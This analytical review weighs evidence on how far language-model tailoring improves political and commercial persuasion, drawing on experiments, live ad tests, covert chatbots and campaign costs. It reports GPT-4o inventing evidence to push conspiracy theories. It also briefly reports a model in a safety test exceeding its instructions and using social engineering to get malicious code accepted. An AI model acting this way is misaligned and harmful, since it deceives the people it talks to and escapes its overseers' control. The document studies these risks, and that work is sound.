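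Human persuaders said that in 71 per cent of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based mainly on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so those who relied on facts may have differed in skill from the others.

Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. People may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or each claim may persuade them a little more. The third possibility, which matters most for tailoring, is that a model that makes many claims is more likely to hit on the argument that a given person finds convincing.

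Suppose there are ten arguments for a policy and each person finds only one of them convincing. An ad with room for one argument persuades a tenth of its audience. A profile that doubles the chance of picking the right argument raises that to a fifth. A chatbot that presents all ten persuades everyone, so a profile adds nothing.

In that case, volume would substitute for tailoring. That substitution would also weaken a conclusion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which treats the small benefit of personal data as support for the view that people respond to messages in similar ways. In the invented example, people respond very differently, and the profile still adds nothing to the conversation's effect. Such an experiment would not show that the same profile could double the effect of an ad.

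In the fourth experiment, the AI also outperformed humans at raising real money. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The researchers told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, so here too it relied on information rather than a profile of the donor.

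Most of the effect on attitudes had disappeared when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

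### Arguing for things that are false

El-Sayed and colleagues list misrepresenting information among the ways manipulation works, so experiments with deliberately misleading chatbots are closer to manipulation than most of this research. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four such experiments with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false.

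The table shows the results of the first three experiments, which all used GPT-4o. Belief is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | Share of claims that were clearly false when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

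In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference; standard GPT-4o still argued for the theory in 97 per cent of cases. People also rated the model's arguments more highly when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one. They seem to be poor at noticing falsehoods in general. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

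Instructing the model to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds. This seems to conflict with the test in which making up information didn't help a model persuade people about politics, but the subject matter may explain the difference. There are usually enough true facts to argue either side of a policy, so a model has little need to invent more. There is much less true evidence that the government is spraying chemicals from aircraft, so a model arguing that it is has to make evidence up.

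The harm was reversible, at least in the short run. After the first experiment, a second conversation in which the model corrected its false claims left belief 5.8 points below its starting level. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. The misleading conversations changed participants' beliefs but had little effect on the mock social media posts they wrote.

GPT-4o tailored each conversation closely, addressing a theory the person had described in their own words and responding to their replies. One participant, who was 49 per cent sure that the government uses "chemtrails" to control behaviour, told the model that chemtrails seemed to affect more than behaviour. The model supplied invented evidence, and the participant ended up 99 per cent sure. The results show that a chatbot can mislead people. But Costello and colleagues had no group that read a fixed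 article making the same false claims, so they did not test whether a chatbot misleads people more effectively than a well-written false article.

### What answering people is worth

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversation shifted people's views about 3 to 3.6 points more than a fixed text did. That difference is plausibly the most that responding to what people said could have added, and the real contribution is probably smaller. The fixed text was 200 words long, while the unrestricted AI in the later study by Hackenburg and colleagues wrote nearly 1,900 words over a typical conversation. A chatbot could benefit from that extra length even if it ignored everything people said. People in a conversation also have to think and write about the issue, which might change their views whatever the chatbot replies.

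Any advantage of conversation over fixed text may also fade. A month after the first experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the conversations with GPT-4o had an effect of 3.2 points, compared with 3.0 for the fixed text. The difference is uncertain by nearly 2 points either way, so some benefit could remain. Argyle and colleagues tested shorter conversations and found no clear advantage even at first.

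Researchers could isolate the effect of responding to what participants say by comparing an ordinary chatbot with one that can't read their replies. The second chatbot would write all its messages in advance, matching the first chatbot's in length and number of claims. Participants would still type a reply to each message, so both groups would do the same amount of thinking and writing.

A chatbot that ignores a direct question seems rude or broken. That could make the ordinary chatbot look better than it is, just as a mismatched message makes a tailored one look better. Researchers could reduce this problem by telling participants in the second group that they will read a series of prepared messages and comment on each.

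Giving a profile to half the chatbots in each group would also test whether conversation makes profiles redundant. If profiles help the chatbots that can't read replies but not the ones that can, then answering people is itself a form of tailoring, one that the 0.43-point estimate mostly leaves out. If profiles help neither, it is more likely that the same arguments work on most people or that models use personal data badly.

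Even with attitudes measured beforehand, the experiment would need about 3,500 people per group to detect a 1-point benefit from answering people, and about 19,000 per group to detect a profile effect of 0.43 points.

A similar design could test systems that respond to things people don't say. *Sensed but Not Told*, from November 2026, concerns adaptation to physiological signals, which neither an advertiser's profile nor a typed reply contains. Giving the system another person's signals would show whether it matters that the signals are the user's own, but a third group with no signals would be needed to show whether the right signals help or the wrong ones hurt. People have much more control over what they type than over how their bodies react, so an advantage from these signals would raise more concern about manipulation than an advantage from people's answers to questions.

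## Language-model tailoring in real use

Outside an experiment, people can ignore an ad or a chatbot, so evidence from real use also reflects whether a message gets their attention. There is much less of this evidence than there is from experiments with forced exposure, and little of it compares tailored text with generic text.

### Tailored ads on Facebook and Instagram

The study by El Fraihi and colleagues comes closest to a direct test on a live ad platform. They had three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Llama 3.1) write ads for 20 articles from *The Guardian* on cities, travel and culture. Some ads were for a general audience and others for women, men, adults aged 18 to 24 or adults aged 55 and over.

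When the researchers simply asked for tailored ads, the models were inconsistent, and some ads showed no tailoring at all. But the models kept returning to three approaches, so the researchers asked for each of these explicitly:

- linguistic tailoring changes the tone or addresses the group directly;
- conceptual tailoring adds themes that are not in the article, such as nostalgia for older readers;
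- contextual tailoring stresses parts of the article that might appeal to the group, such as the physical challenge of a hike for men and the scenery for women.

This produced 780 ads. GPT-4o scored them for persuasiveness, relevance and faithfulness to the article, and the researchers used the scores to pick the best ads for a single article. They then ran a separate three-day test in Britain for each of the four groups. Each test showed a picture with no text, with generic text, and with each kind of tailored text. About 12,700 people saw one of these ads. The table shows the percentage who liked, shared, saved or commented on it.

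| Audience | Picture only | Generic | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55 and over | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

El Fraihi and colleagues found no significant overall gain from any of the three approaches. However, their statistical model compares each version with the picture alone, whereas measuring the effect of tailoring requires comparing tailored text with generic text. Pooling the figures in the table gives an engagement rate of 22.0 per cent for tailored ads and 20.6 per cent for generic ones. The difference of 1.4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so tailoring could have raised engagement by as much as 16 per cent or slightly lowered it.

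The picture with no text also had an engagement rate of 20.6 per cent. If adding text did not change engagement with this ad, tailoring the text to different people was unlikely to change it much.

Some differences within groups look larger. The linguistic version did about 6 points better than the generic version among women and young adults, and about 5 points worse among older adults. Each of these differences would be significant on its own, but the table allows twelve such comparisons, and none remains significant after a standard correction for that number.

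In the researchers' own analysis, linguistic tailoring did significantly worse among older adults than its results with other people would predict. They suggest that some audiences dislike ads that openly address them as members of a group. But the linguistic version did about as well among older adults as the picture alone, so it looks worse only than the generic ad.

The researchers also showed the ads to 800 survey participants, whose answers would have been a poor guide to what people did on the platform. Men, women and young adults most often chose the generic ad as the most appealing. Older adults preferred the conceptual version for themselves but thought that people like them would prefer the linguistic one. In the live test, the linguistic version had the lowest engagement of the three tailored versions among older adults.

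Tailoring may have made the ads slightly cheaper. In each group, the cheapest tailored version cost 7 to 23 per cent less per engagement than the generic ad. El Fraihi and colleagues conclude that Meta's delivery system favours tailored ads even when users do not respond to them more. But these percentages overstate the benefit of tailoring, because they use the cheapest of three versions, chosen after seeing the results. Of the twelve tailored ads, six cost less per engagement than the generic one, three cost the same and three cost more. Among women, the picture alone was as cheap as any tailored ad.

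The study has several other limits. It used one travel article, and only about 480 to 820 people saw each version. The platform's test is not truly randomized, because delivery optimization still determines who sees each ad. The models date from 2024, and they wrote for broad groups such as "women" rather than for individuals. Liking a travel picture also doesn't show that someone has changed their mind. The results count against the idea that tailoring transforms an ordinary ad campaign, but they don't rule out a modest commercial benefit.

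### Who saw the tailored ads

El Fraihi and colleagues then tested whether tailored wording could change who saw an ad. They removed all targeting by age, sex and interests, ran 30 copies of each ad for 12 hours, and recorded whom Meta showed them to. The table shows what percentage of the people reached belonged to the intended group. The figures for women are 100 minus the percentage of men.

| Intended audience | Picture only | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
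|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 37.4 | 45.6 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| Men | 62.7 | 64.2 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| Aged 55 and over | 14.1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 14.7 |

The largest shifts towards an intended audience were about 8 percentage points, for women and for young adults. These figures compare tailored text with no text, so part of each shift could come from adding any text at all. Comparing the linguistic ads for men and women avoids that problem, because only the wording differed. Men made up 64 per cent of the audience for one and 54 per cent for the other.

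Two of the three ads written for older adults reached a smaller share of older people than the picture alone did. El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that when Meta's models do not associate an article with a group, wording aimed at that group may only make the ad seem less relevant to everyone else. An advertiser who wants to reach older people would do better to set an age range than to rely on the text.

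The researchers think this effect on delivery may be a bigger risk than any extra persuasiveness. A rule against targeting by sex, for example, would not stop an advertiser from using wording to steer an ad towards women. A language model makes such wording very easy to produce, but the method is not new. Ali and colleagues had already shown that the pictures and subject of an ad can shift its audience much further.

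### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

A chatbot that people already use for other things does not have to compete for their attention as an ad does, so it might persuade them without their noticing. Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

Kalla randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used the same kind of chatbot without this modification. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

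Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. These effects are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points on a policy question with two answers, or about 1 and 9 points on a 0 to 100 attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25.

The smaller effect may be zero. If the three groups were the same size, its margin of error would be roughly 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations, depending on how well people's earlier views predict their later ones. But even at the top of that range, covert persuasion would have had only about a third of the open conversation's effect.

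Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Many participants from the same pool changed their answers when they had to listen to an argument, which supports this reading. Survey experiments may therefore accurately show what happens in a persuasive conversation but still mislead about politics, because such conversations are rare in ordinary life.

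There are two plausible reasons why the covert chatbot had so little effect. People may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, in which case many participants heard no arguments. If covert arguments work as well as open ones, the result is consistent with one participant in eleven having had the equivalent of a full conversation. Alternatively, most participants may have heard something, but a brief point in the middle of another discussion may persuade much less than a sustained argument.

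The average effect does not show which of these explanations is right. If the problem was a lack of opportunities, a chatbot that steered people towards politics more often could persuade more of them, although they might also notice the steering. If brief covert arguments are weak, raising the topic more often would help much less.

The experiment did not compare tailored arguments with generic ones. But the covert chatbot argued against each person's view, which required knowing more about that person than most advertisers do. It also hid its purpose, which makes it closer to manipulation than an ad from a known campaign, even if its arguments were honest. The result is therefore some of the best evidence against large effects from hidden, adaptive persuasion. However, the experiment covered only one policy, and a shift of 1 percentage point could still matter if a company produced it among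 all the users of a popular chatbot.

### Covert comments on Reddit

In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a trial that could have directly measured the effect of tailoring. They posted comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A language model wrote the comments, tailoring some to the person who had started the discussion and leaving others generic.

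They did this without the forum users' knowledge or consent. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash, so they never published a comparison of tailored and generic comments.

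According to Linch, the AI accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing people's minds. This ranking compares AI with people, so it does not show what tailoring contributed. The forum's posters have also asked to hear counterarguments, so they are easier to engage than someone scrolling past an ad.

Linch contrasts this result with an OpenAI test in which paid raters judged arguments like those on the forum, and GPT-4o ranked at only about the 78th percentile. Linch thinks the gap suggests that controlled tests can understate what AI does in practice, partly because researchers have to follow ethical rules that real manipulators ignore. But the two tests measured different things, since an argument can impress a paid rater without changing anyone's mind.

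The false identities may explain part of the accounts' success. A claim to have lived through something makes an argument more convincing and makes it awkward to dispute. This is manipulation by misrepresentation, as in phishing, and a made-up life story could work even if the writer knew nothing about the reader. People ran fake accounts long before language models, so measuring what the models add would require comparing them with human commenters who were equally free to lie.

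### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

A growing number of American campaigns, including that of West Virginia Democrat Ace Parsi, used language models to text voters before the November 2026 midterms. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* explains that a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns give the chatbots approved material to draw on. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds.

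Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which specializes in such texts, told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more messages. He also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or only about one for every hundred texts. The figures may be compatible if the company sends several texts to each person or doesn't count every reply as a conversation.

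According to Tadepalli (2026) in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, one campaign told CBS News that only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted responded to its chatbot. Of those who responded, 10 to 20 per cent stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three people for every thousand targeted. These people probably have more interest in politics or more free time than most.

These figures measure how many people replied, not whether they changed their opinions. The vendors who spoke to NPR did not use a control group or compare the chatbots' replies with prepared messages.

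The texts may be more useful for gathering information. NPR reports that the chatbots collect information about what each voter wants, which campaigns use to shape later messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, models given people's own reasons for their views were only slightly more persuasive, even though a voter's own explanation of what worries them should be a better basis for tailoring than their age or party.

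Voters may also resent hearing from a machine. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that research on AI persuasion has mostly ignored whether people see such outreach as legitimate. An experiment that pays people to talk to a chatbot would not show how many voters lose respect for a candidate who sends them one.

California and North Dakota require campaigns to say in the first message if the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant. Josh Justice, who runs a rival texting company, told NPR that a disclaimer makes AI texting more ethical but "defeats the purpose".

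Much of the campaigns' other use of AI did not involve talking to voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Republican strategists were using AI to simulate voters' reactions to events and track public opinion on social media. Persuasive phone calls by AI agents were still "on the horizon".

### Automated ads and influence operations

Generative AI in advertising is probably used most through the ad platforms' own tools. Many advertisers presumably use these tools to save time, so the number of ads made with them indicates how popular the tools are but doesn't measure how well the ads work.

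These tools could also tailor ads without anyone planning it. If a platform writes ten versions of an ad and shows each one to the people who seem most likely to respond, different people will see different messages, even though no model wrote anything for a particular reader. This extends the method of testing many ads and keeping the good ones. A fair test would compare the model's ads with ads by human copywriters, using the same delivery system for both.

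Covert influence operations are campaigns, often run by states, that hide who is behind them. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first report covered five operations and rated them on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2, and that many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because no one else was replying.

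The scale measures how widely content spreads rather than whether it persuades anyone. A widely shared post may change nobody's mind, and a successful private approach to one official could score very low. The first report is also more than two years old, and companies can report only the operations they catch.

Later reports describe a wider range of uses. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies, extremists who used it to expand recruitment, and influence operations that used it to produce content quickly in many languages. The institute adds that these examples do not show how effective AI influence is. The examples do suggest that operators value AI for speed, translation and disguise, which could help them even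 if tailored text persuaded no better than generic text.

### The argument from missing evidence

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers. Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments like this, we should be able to see the results by now. Every campaign and intelligence agency can use this technology, yet Tadepalli finds no sign of it working in elections, in influence operations or on social media.

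Much of the case rests on the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that. Tadepalli reasons that if the ads had changed many minds late in the race, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, and Republicans lost badly.

This is good evidence that the ads did not have a huge effect, but it does not rule out a smaller one. The other causes of a four-point polling error could easily have hidden a late 1-point gain for Republicans. Polls also already count anyone the ads persuaded earlier in the campaign. And in an "AI-generated" ad, a model may have made the video without any tailoring.

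In earlier field experiments, Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the effect of ordinary campaign contact late in a general election was zero. AI ads that worked exactly as well as ordinary ones would therefore also have had no visible effect. The lack of a visible effect in the midterms is evidence against claims that AI is vastly more persuasive than existing advertising, but it cannot show whether tailoring makes an ad slightly better.

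Tadepalli explains the gap by arguing that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants agree to give their attention, may not hold their views strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Linch reaches a similar conclusion, rating current AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, broadly defined, and giving more weight to its apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments.

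The main reply is that successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect. *AI and the Future of American Politics* suggests that the most important uses of AI in the midterms may not become known until 2027 or later. Companies that sell AI texting told NPR that their clients prefer not to discuss it, partly to protect their methods and partly because the clients don't know how the public would react. Tadepalli also mentions that the Midas Project discovered hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts persuaded anyone, but nobody has measured their effect.

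The lack of evidence counts for more if an effect would probably have been discovered. Suppose it initially seems equally likely that AI persuasion moves elections by several points or by a small fraction of a point. If a large effect would be discovered 80 per cent of the time and a small one 5 per cent of the time, then finding nothing makes the small effect almost five times as likely as the large one (95 to 20). If secrecy cut the chance of discovering a large effect to 30 per cent, the small effect would be only about 1.4 times as likely (95 to 70). In either case, finding nothing would barely help to distinguish a small effect from none (95 to 100).

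Kalla's experiment avoids much of this problem because it measured the results of covert persuasion instead of waiting for someone to discover them. It found little effect, which makes it less likely that hidden chatbot persuasion is already moving large numbers of voters. It did not test fake identities or a relationship built over months with a single target, and it provides little evidence about future systems. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, thinks AI influence is within the human range today but could soon go well beyond it.

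Polls and surveys of ordinary users would not detect an attempt to influence a few carefully chosen people. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026, a model went beyond its instructions while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Among other things, it used social engineering to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Such an attacker needs to deceive only one person and has good reason to learn about that person first, as in the phishing trials, where tailoring had its clearest benefit.

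## Cost, reach and an estimate of the uplift

A chatbot can be very persuasive and still change few minds if most people never talk to it. The number of people a campaign persuades is the product of three terms:

people persuaded = people reached × share who engage × effect on those who engage

Dividing the campaign's total cost by this number gives the cost per persuaded person. Suppose a campaign spends $30,000 texting a million people, 1 per cent of them reply, and the chatbot persuades 5 per cent of those who reply. The campaign has then persuaded 500 people at $60 each. Doubling the reply rate would reduce the cost per persuaded person by the same amount as doubling the share of repliers who are persuaded.

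### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate all three terms in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots*. They began with two survey experiments on 10,417 people. In the first, participants either discussed immigration with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Both raised the share of participants in support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the increase was still about 5 points five weeks later. The chatbot was no more persuasive when it posed as a human.

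The second experiment compared a newer Claude model with 30- to 60-second campaign video ads on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Again, the chatbot and the ads persuaded about the same share of people overall.

The researchers then worked out what each method would cost outside a survey. Campaign practitioners told them that video ads had recently cost about $50 per 1,000 views. The researchers assumed that a real ad has only 1 per cent of its survey effect, which reduces an effect of 5 percentage points to 0.05. At that rate, an ad persuades one person for every 2,000 views, which costs $100.

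For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to:

- Ads on Meta inviting people to chat cost $3.68 per conversation, including 5 cents to run the model.
- Similar ads offering $1 for a chat cost $2.64 per conversation.
- Recruiting through Prolific, a site where people take surveys for pay, cost $2.39 per conversation.

Here they assumed the full survey effect of 5 points, or one person persuaded for every 20 conversations. That gives costs of $74, $53 and $48. Simon gives the published version's range as $48 to $75. The $53 figure counts anyone who typed at least one statement to the chatbot. Counting only people who typed two or more raises it to about $73.

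A "persuaded voter" in these figures is someone who gives a different answer to a policy question five weeks later. Nobody checked how these people voted. In the field experiments that Kalla and Broockman reviewed, changing votes late in a general election was much harder.

### The assumption behind the ranking

The 1 per cent assumption is deliberately pessimistic. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14, and the researchers used the lowest. The table shows the cost per persuaded person when both methods keep the same share of their survey effect.

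| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video ad | Chatbot, Prolific | Chatbot, unpaid Meta ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,780 | $7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $341 | $526 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80 | $123 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 | $74 |

The published comparison takes the ad's cost from the top row and the chatbot's from the bottom row. Within any single row, the chatbot costs 48 to 74 times as much as the ad, because a conversation costs $2.39 to $3.68, a view costs 5 cents, and both had the same effect in the survey. Even if the chatbot keeps its full effect, it is cheaper than the ad only if the ad keeps less than about 2 per cent of its own.

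The ranking also depends on the price of the ad. YouTube ads of this kind cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, according to Google's data. At those prices, persuading one voter costs $5 to $16 even under the 1 per cent assumption, less than any of the chatbot figures.

The chatbot arguably deserves a smaller discount, because an ad view counts even if the person wasn't paying attention, whereas the cost of a conversation already includes the cost of reaching people who ignored the invitation. But counting 100 per cent of the chatbot's effect is too generous. Chen and colleagues read the transcripts and found that Prolific users were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who came from Meta. Some of the reasons for discounting the ad so heavily, such as voters having heard the arguments before, also apply to a chatbot.

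Chatbots compare better with campaign videos when they use newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two further experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, four models raised support for the immigration policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9.

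The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because the video failed to load and the researchers had to use the effect from their 2025 study. That effect was 9.7 points before they adjusted it for differences between the two samples.

If these advantages of roughly 1.5 and 2.3 times lasted for five weeks, which the researchers did not test, a chatbot at full effect would be cheaper than an ad only if the ad kept less than 3 to 5 per cent of its effect. That threshold is still well below the experts' median of 14 per cent. On current evidence, a campaign that wants to change the most minds for its money should probably still buy ads.

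### Getting people to talk

Chatbots are also hard to use on a large scale. The Meta ad that offered $1 reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations (0.9 per cent) in which the person made at least two statements. The ad without payment reached 14,523 accounts and led to 55 conversations (0.4 per cent) of at least one statement. In 59 per cent of the paid chats that people opened, they typed nothing.

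Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the paid ad to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people. Recruiting every American user of Prolific, about 110,000 people, would persuade only 5,500 more. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them under the 1 per cent assumption, or about 290,000 under the experts' median.

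A real campaign had a similar response rate. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 responded, again 0.9 per cent.

If every response became a full conversation with a lasting effect of 5 points, the texts persuaded about 500 people. Taylor won by a wide margin, and nobody measured whether the texts contributed.

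### The part that tailoring adds

None of these costs isolates the effect of tailoring, because the experiments did not vary how much the chatbot knew about each person. The most precise estimate of that effect comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which found that personal data added 0.43 points, a relative gain of about 5 per cent (confidence interval roughly 3 to 8 per cent).

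A gain of that size would cut a cost of $100 per persuaded person to about $95, and a cost of $48 to about $46. In the Wisconsin example, it would account for about 24 of the 500 people. The same study estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points, nearly four times as much as personal data did.

The number of people who change sides depends on how many were near the middle of the attitude scale, so the 0.43 points can't go directly into the cost formula as 0.43 per cent of voters. If answers follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 25, shifting everyone by 0.43 points moves about 0.7 per cent of people past the midpoint. If opinion is polarized and only 2 per cent of people are within 5 points of the middle, the same shift moves less than 0.1 per cent past it.

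The two kinds of measure can also rank methods differently. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot and the videos persuaded almost exactly the same share of people, but the videos did slightly better on the full five-point scale, and the difference was statistically significant.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points. But across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. Applying the 5 per cent gain to votes therefore assumes that tailoring increases the effect on votes by the same proportion as the effect on attitudes, which nobody has tested.

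Personal data may also help more in an ad than in a conversation, because an ad gets no replies. For fixed political messages, the margin of error in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment allows a gain from tailoring of up to about 15 per cent.

Tailoring could also raise the share of people who engage. The results of El Fraihi and colleagues' live test on Facebook and Instagram are consistent with anything from a slight loss to a 16 per cent gain in engagement. The two gains would multiply, but both are unlikely to be at the top of their ranges.

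A reasonable estimate is that tailoring by a language model makes political persuasion about 5 per cent more effective than the same model's generic messages, with a plausible range from zero to about 20 per cent. At the top of the range, persuasion that costs $100 with generic messages would cost $83 with tailored ones. The range is a judgement based on several different experiments, not a confidence interval. Tailoring can also backfire, so the lower limit of zero assumes that a campaign tests its messages and would go back to the generic one if that happened.

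The gain over a campaign's existing targeting is probably smaller still, because a campaign that shows different ads to Democrats and Republicans already gets some of the benefit of tailoring.

These figures do not apply to fraud. In the phishing trial by Czybik and colleagues, tailoring raised the click rate from 3.9 to 10.0 per cent. That would cut the cost per click by about 60 per cent if tailored emails cost the same to send as untailored ones.

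A gain of 5 per cent justifies tailoring only if the tailoring costs little. A campaign could profitably spend up to 12 cents on personal data for a conversation that costs $2.39, but only a quarter of a cent for an ad view that costs 5 cents.

### What the average leaves out

An average gain of 5 per cent could still matter a great deal to some campaigns or audiences. Language models also make several other things cheaper, some of which don't involve tailoring.

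Writing versions for small groups is tailoring, and low cost makes it practical. If tailoring is worth a quarter of a cent per view, a campaign that pays a copywriter $200 for a tailored version needs 80,000 views to recover the money. A model can write one for a few cents, so the same campaign could tailor its ads to a single neighbourhood or profession. The gain in each group would still be only about 5 per cent, however many groups there were.

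Language is an exception, because people can't respond to an ad they don't understand. Translating it could raise engagement from almost nothing to a normal level. Tom Carroll, who runs the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, said it replies "within 30 seconds, in any language" (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). Translation is a simple form of tailoring that requires knowing only the recipient's language. The largest gains would probably be among language groups that campaigns have considered too small to justify paying a translator.

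Language models make persuasive messages cheaper to produce in large numbers, so groups that could never afford copywriters or canvassers can use them. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* suggests that AI may help candidates with small budgets reach more people.

But cheap writing helps a campaign much less if it still has to pay to reach people. Each conversation through the unpaid Meta ad cost $3.68, of which running the model made up 5 cents, or just over 1 per cent. Those who can reach people for free gain most, such as the operators of fake accounts or a company whose chatbot people already use.

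Rapid testing is also a form of volume, and it could add more than tailoring does. Political professionals were barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade, according to research by Broockman, Kalla and others. *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?* quotes this research, and comes from Grow Progress, a company that works with campaigns on their messages.

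In the ad tests that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, the best of five ads in the 2020 presidential race would have an expected effect of 1.1 points. By the same calculation, the best of 50 would have an effect of about 1.5 points, around 30 per cent more.

A language model can write those 50 ads in minutes, but the campaign still has to find people to test them on. The standard deviation of the ads' true effects was only 0.3 points. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a campaign would need about 7,000 people per ad to reduce the chance error to 0.3 points, or 350,000 people for all 50. Most campaigns could not pay for that, and with a smaller test they would often pick an ad that scored well by chance.

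Testing the instructions given to a chatbot is more practical, because the differences are larger. In the second experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, GPT-5 moved opinion by 20.4 points when told only to persuade, but by 11.0 when told to rely on information. The same instruction to rely on information raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points. These results qualify the earlier finding that supplying more facts is the best strategy. A campaign could lose nearly half of a chatbot's effect by choosing the wrong instructions, far more than it could expect to gain from personal data.

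Campaigns can also use tests to decide whom to target. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that Working America, a canvassing organisation, used early field experiments to find persuadable voters. In one state, this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. If that result is typical, finding persuadable voters, which doesn't require a language model, is worth more than rewording the message for each of them.

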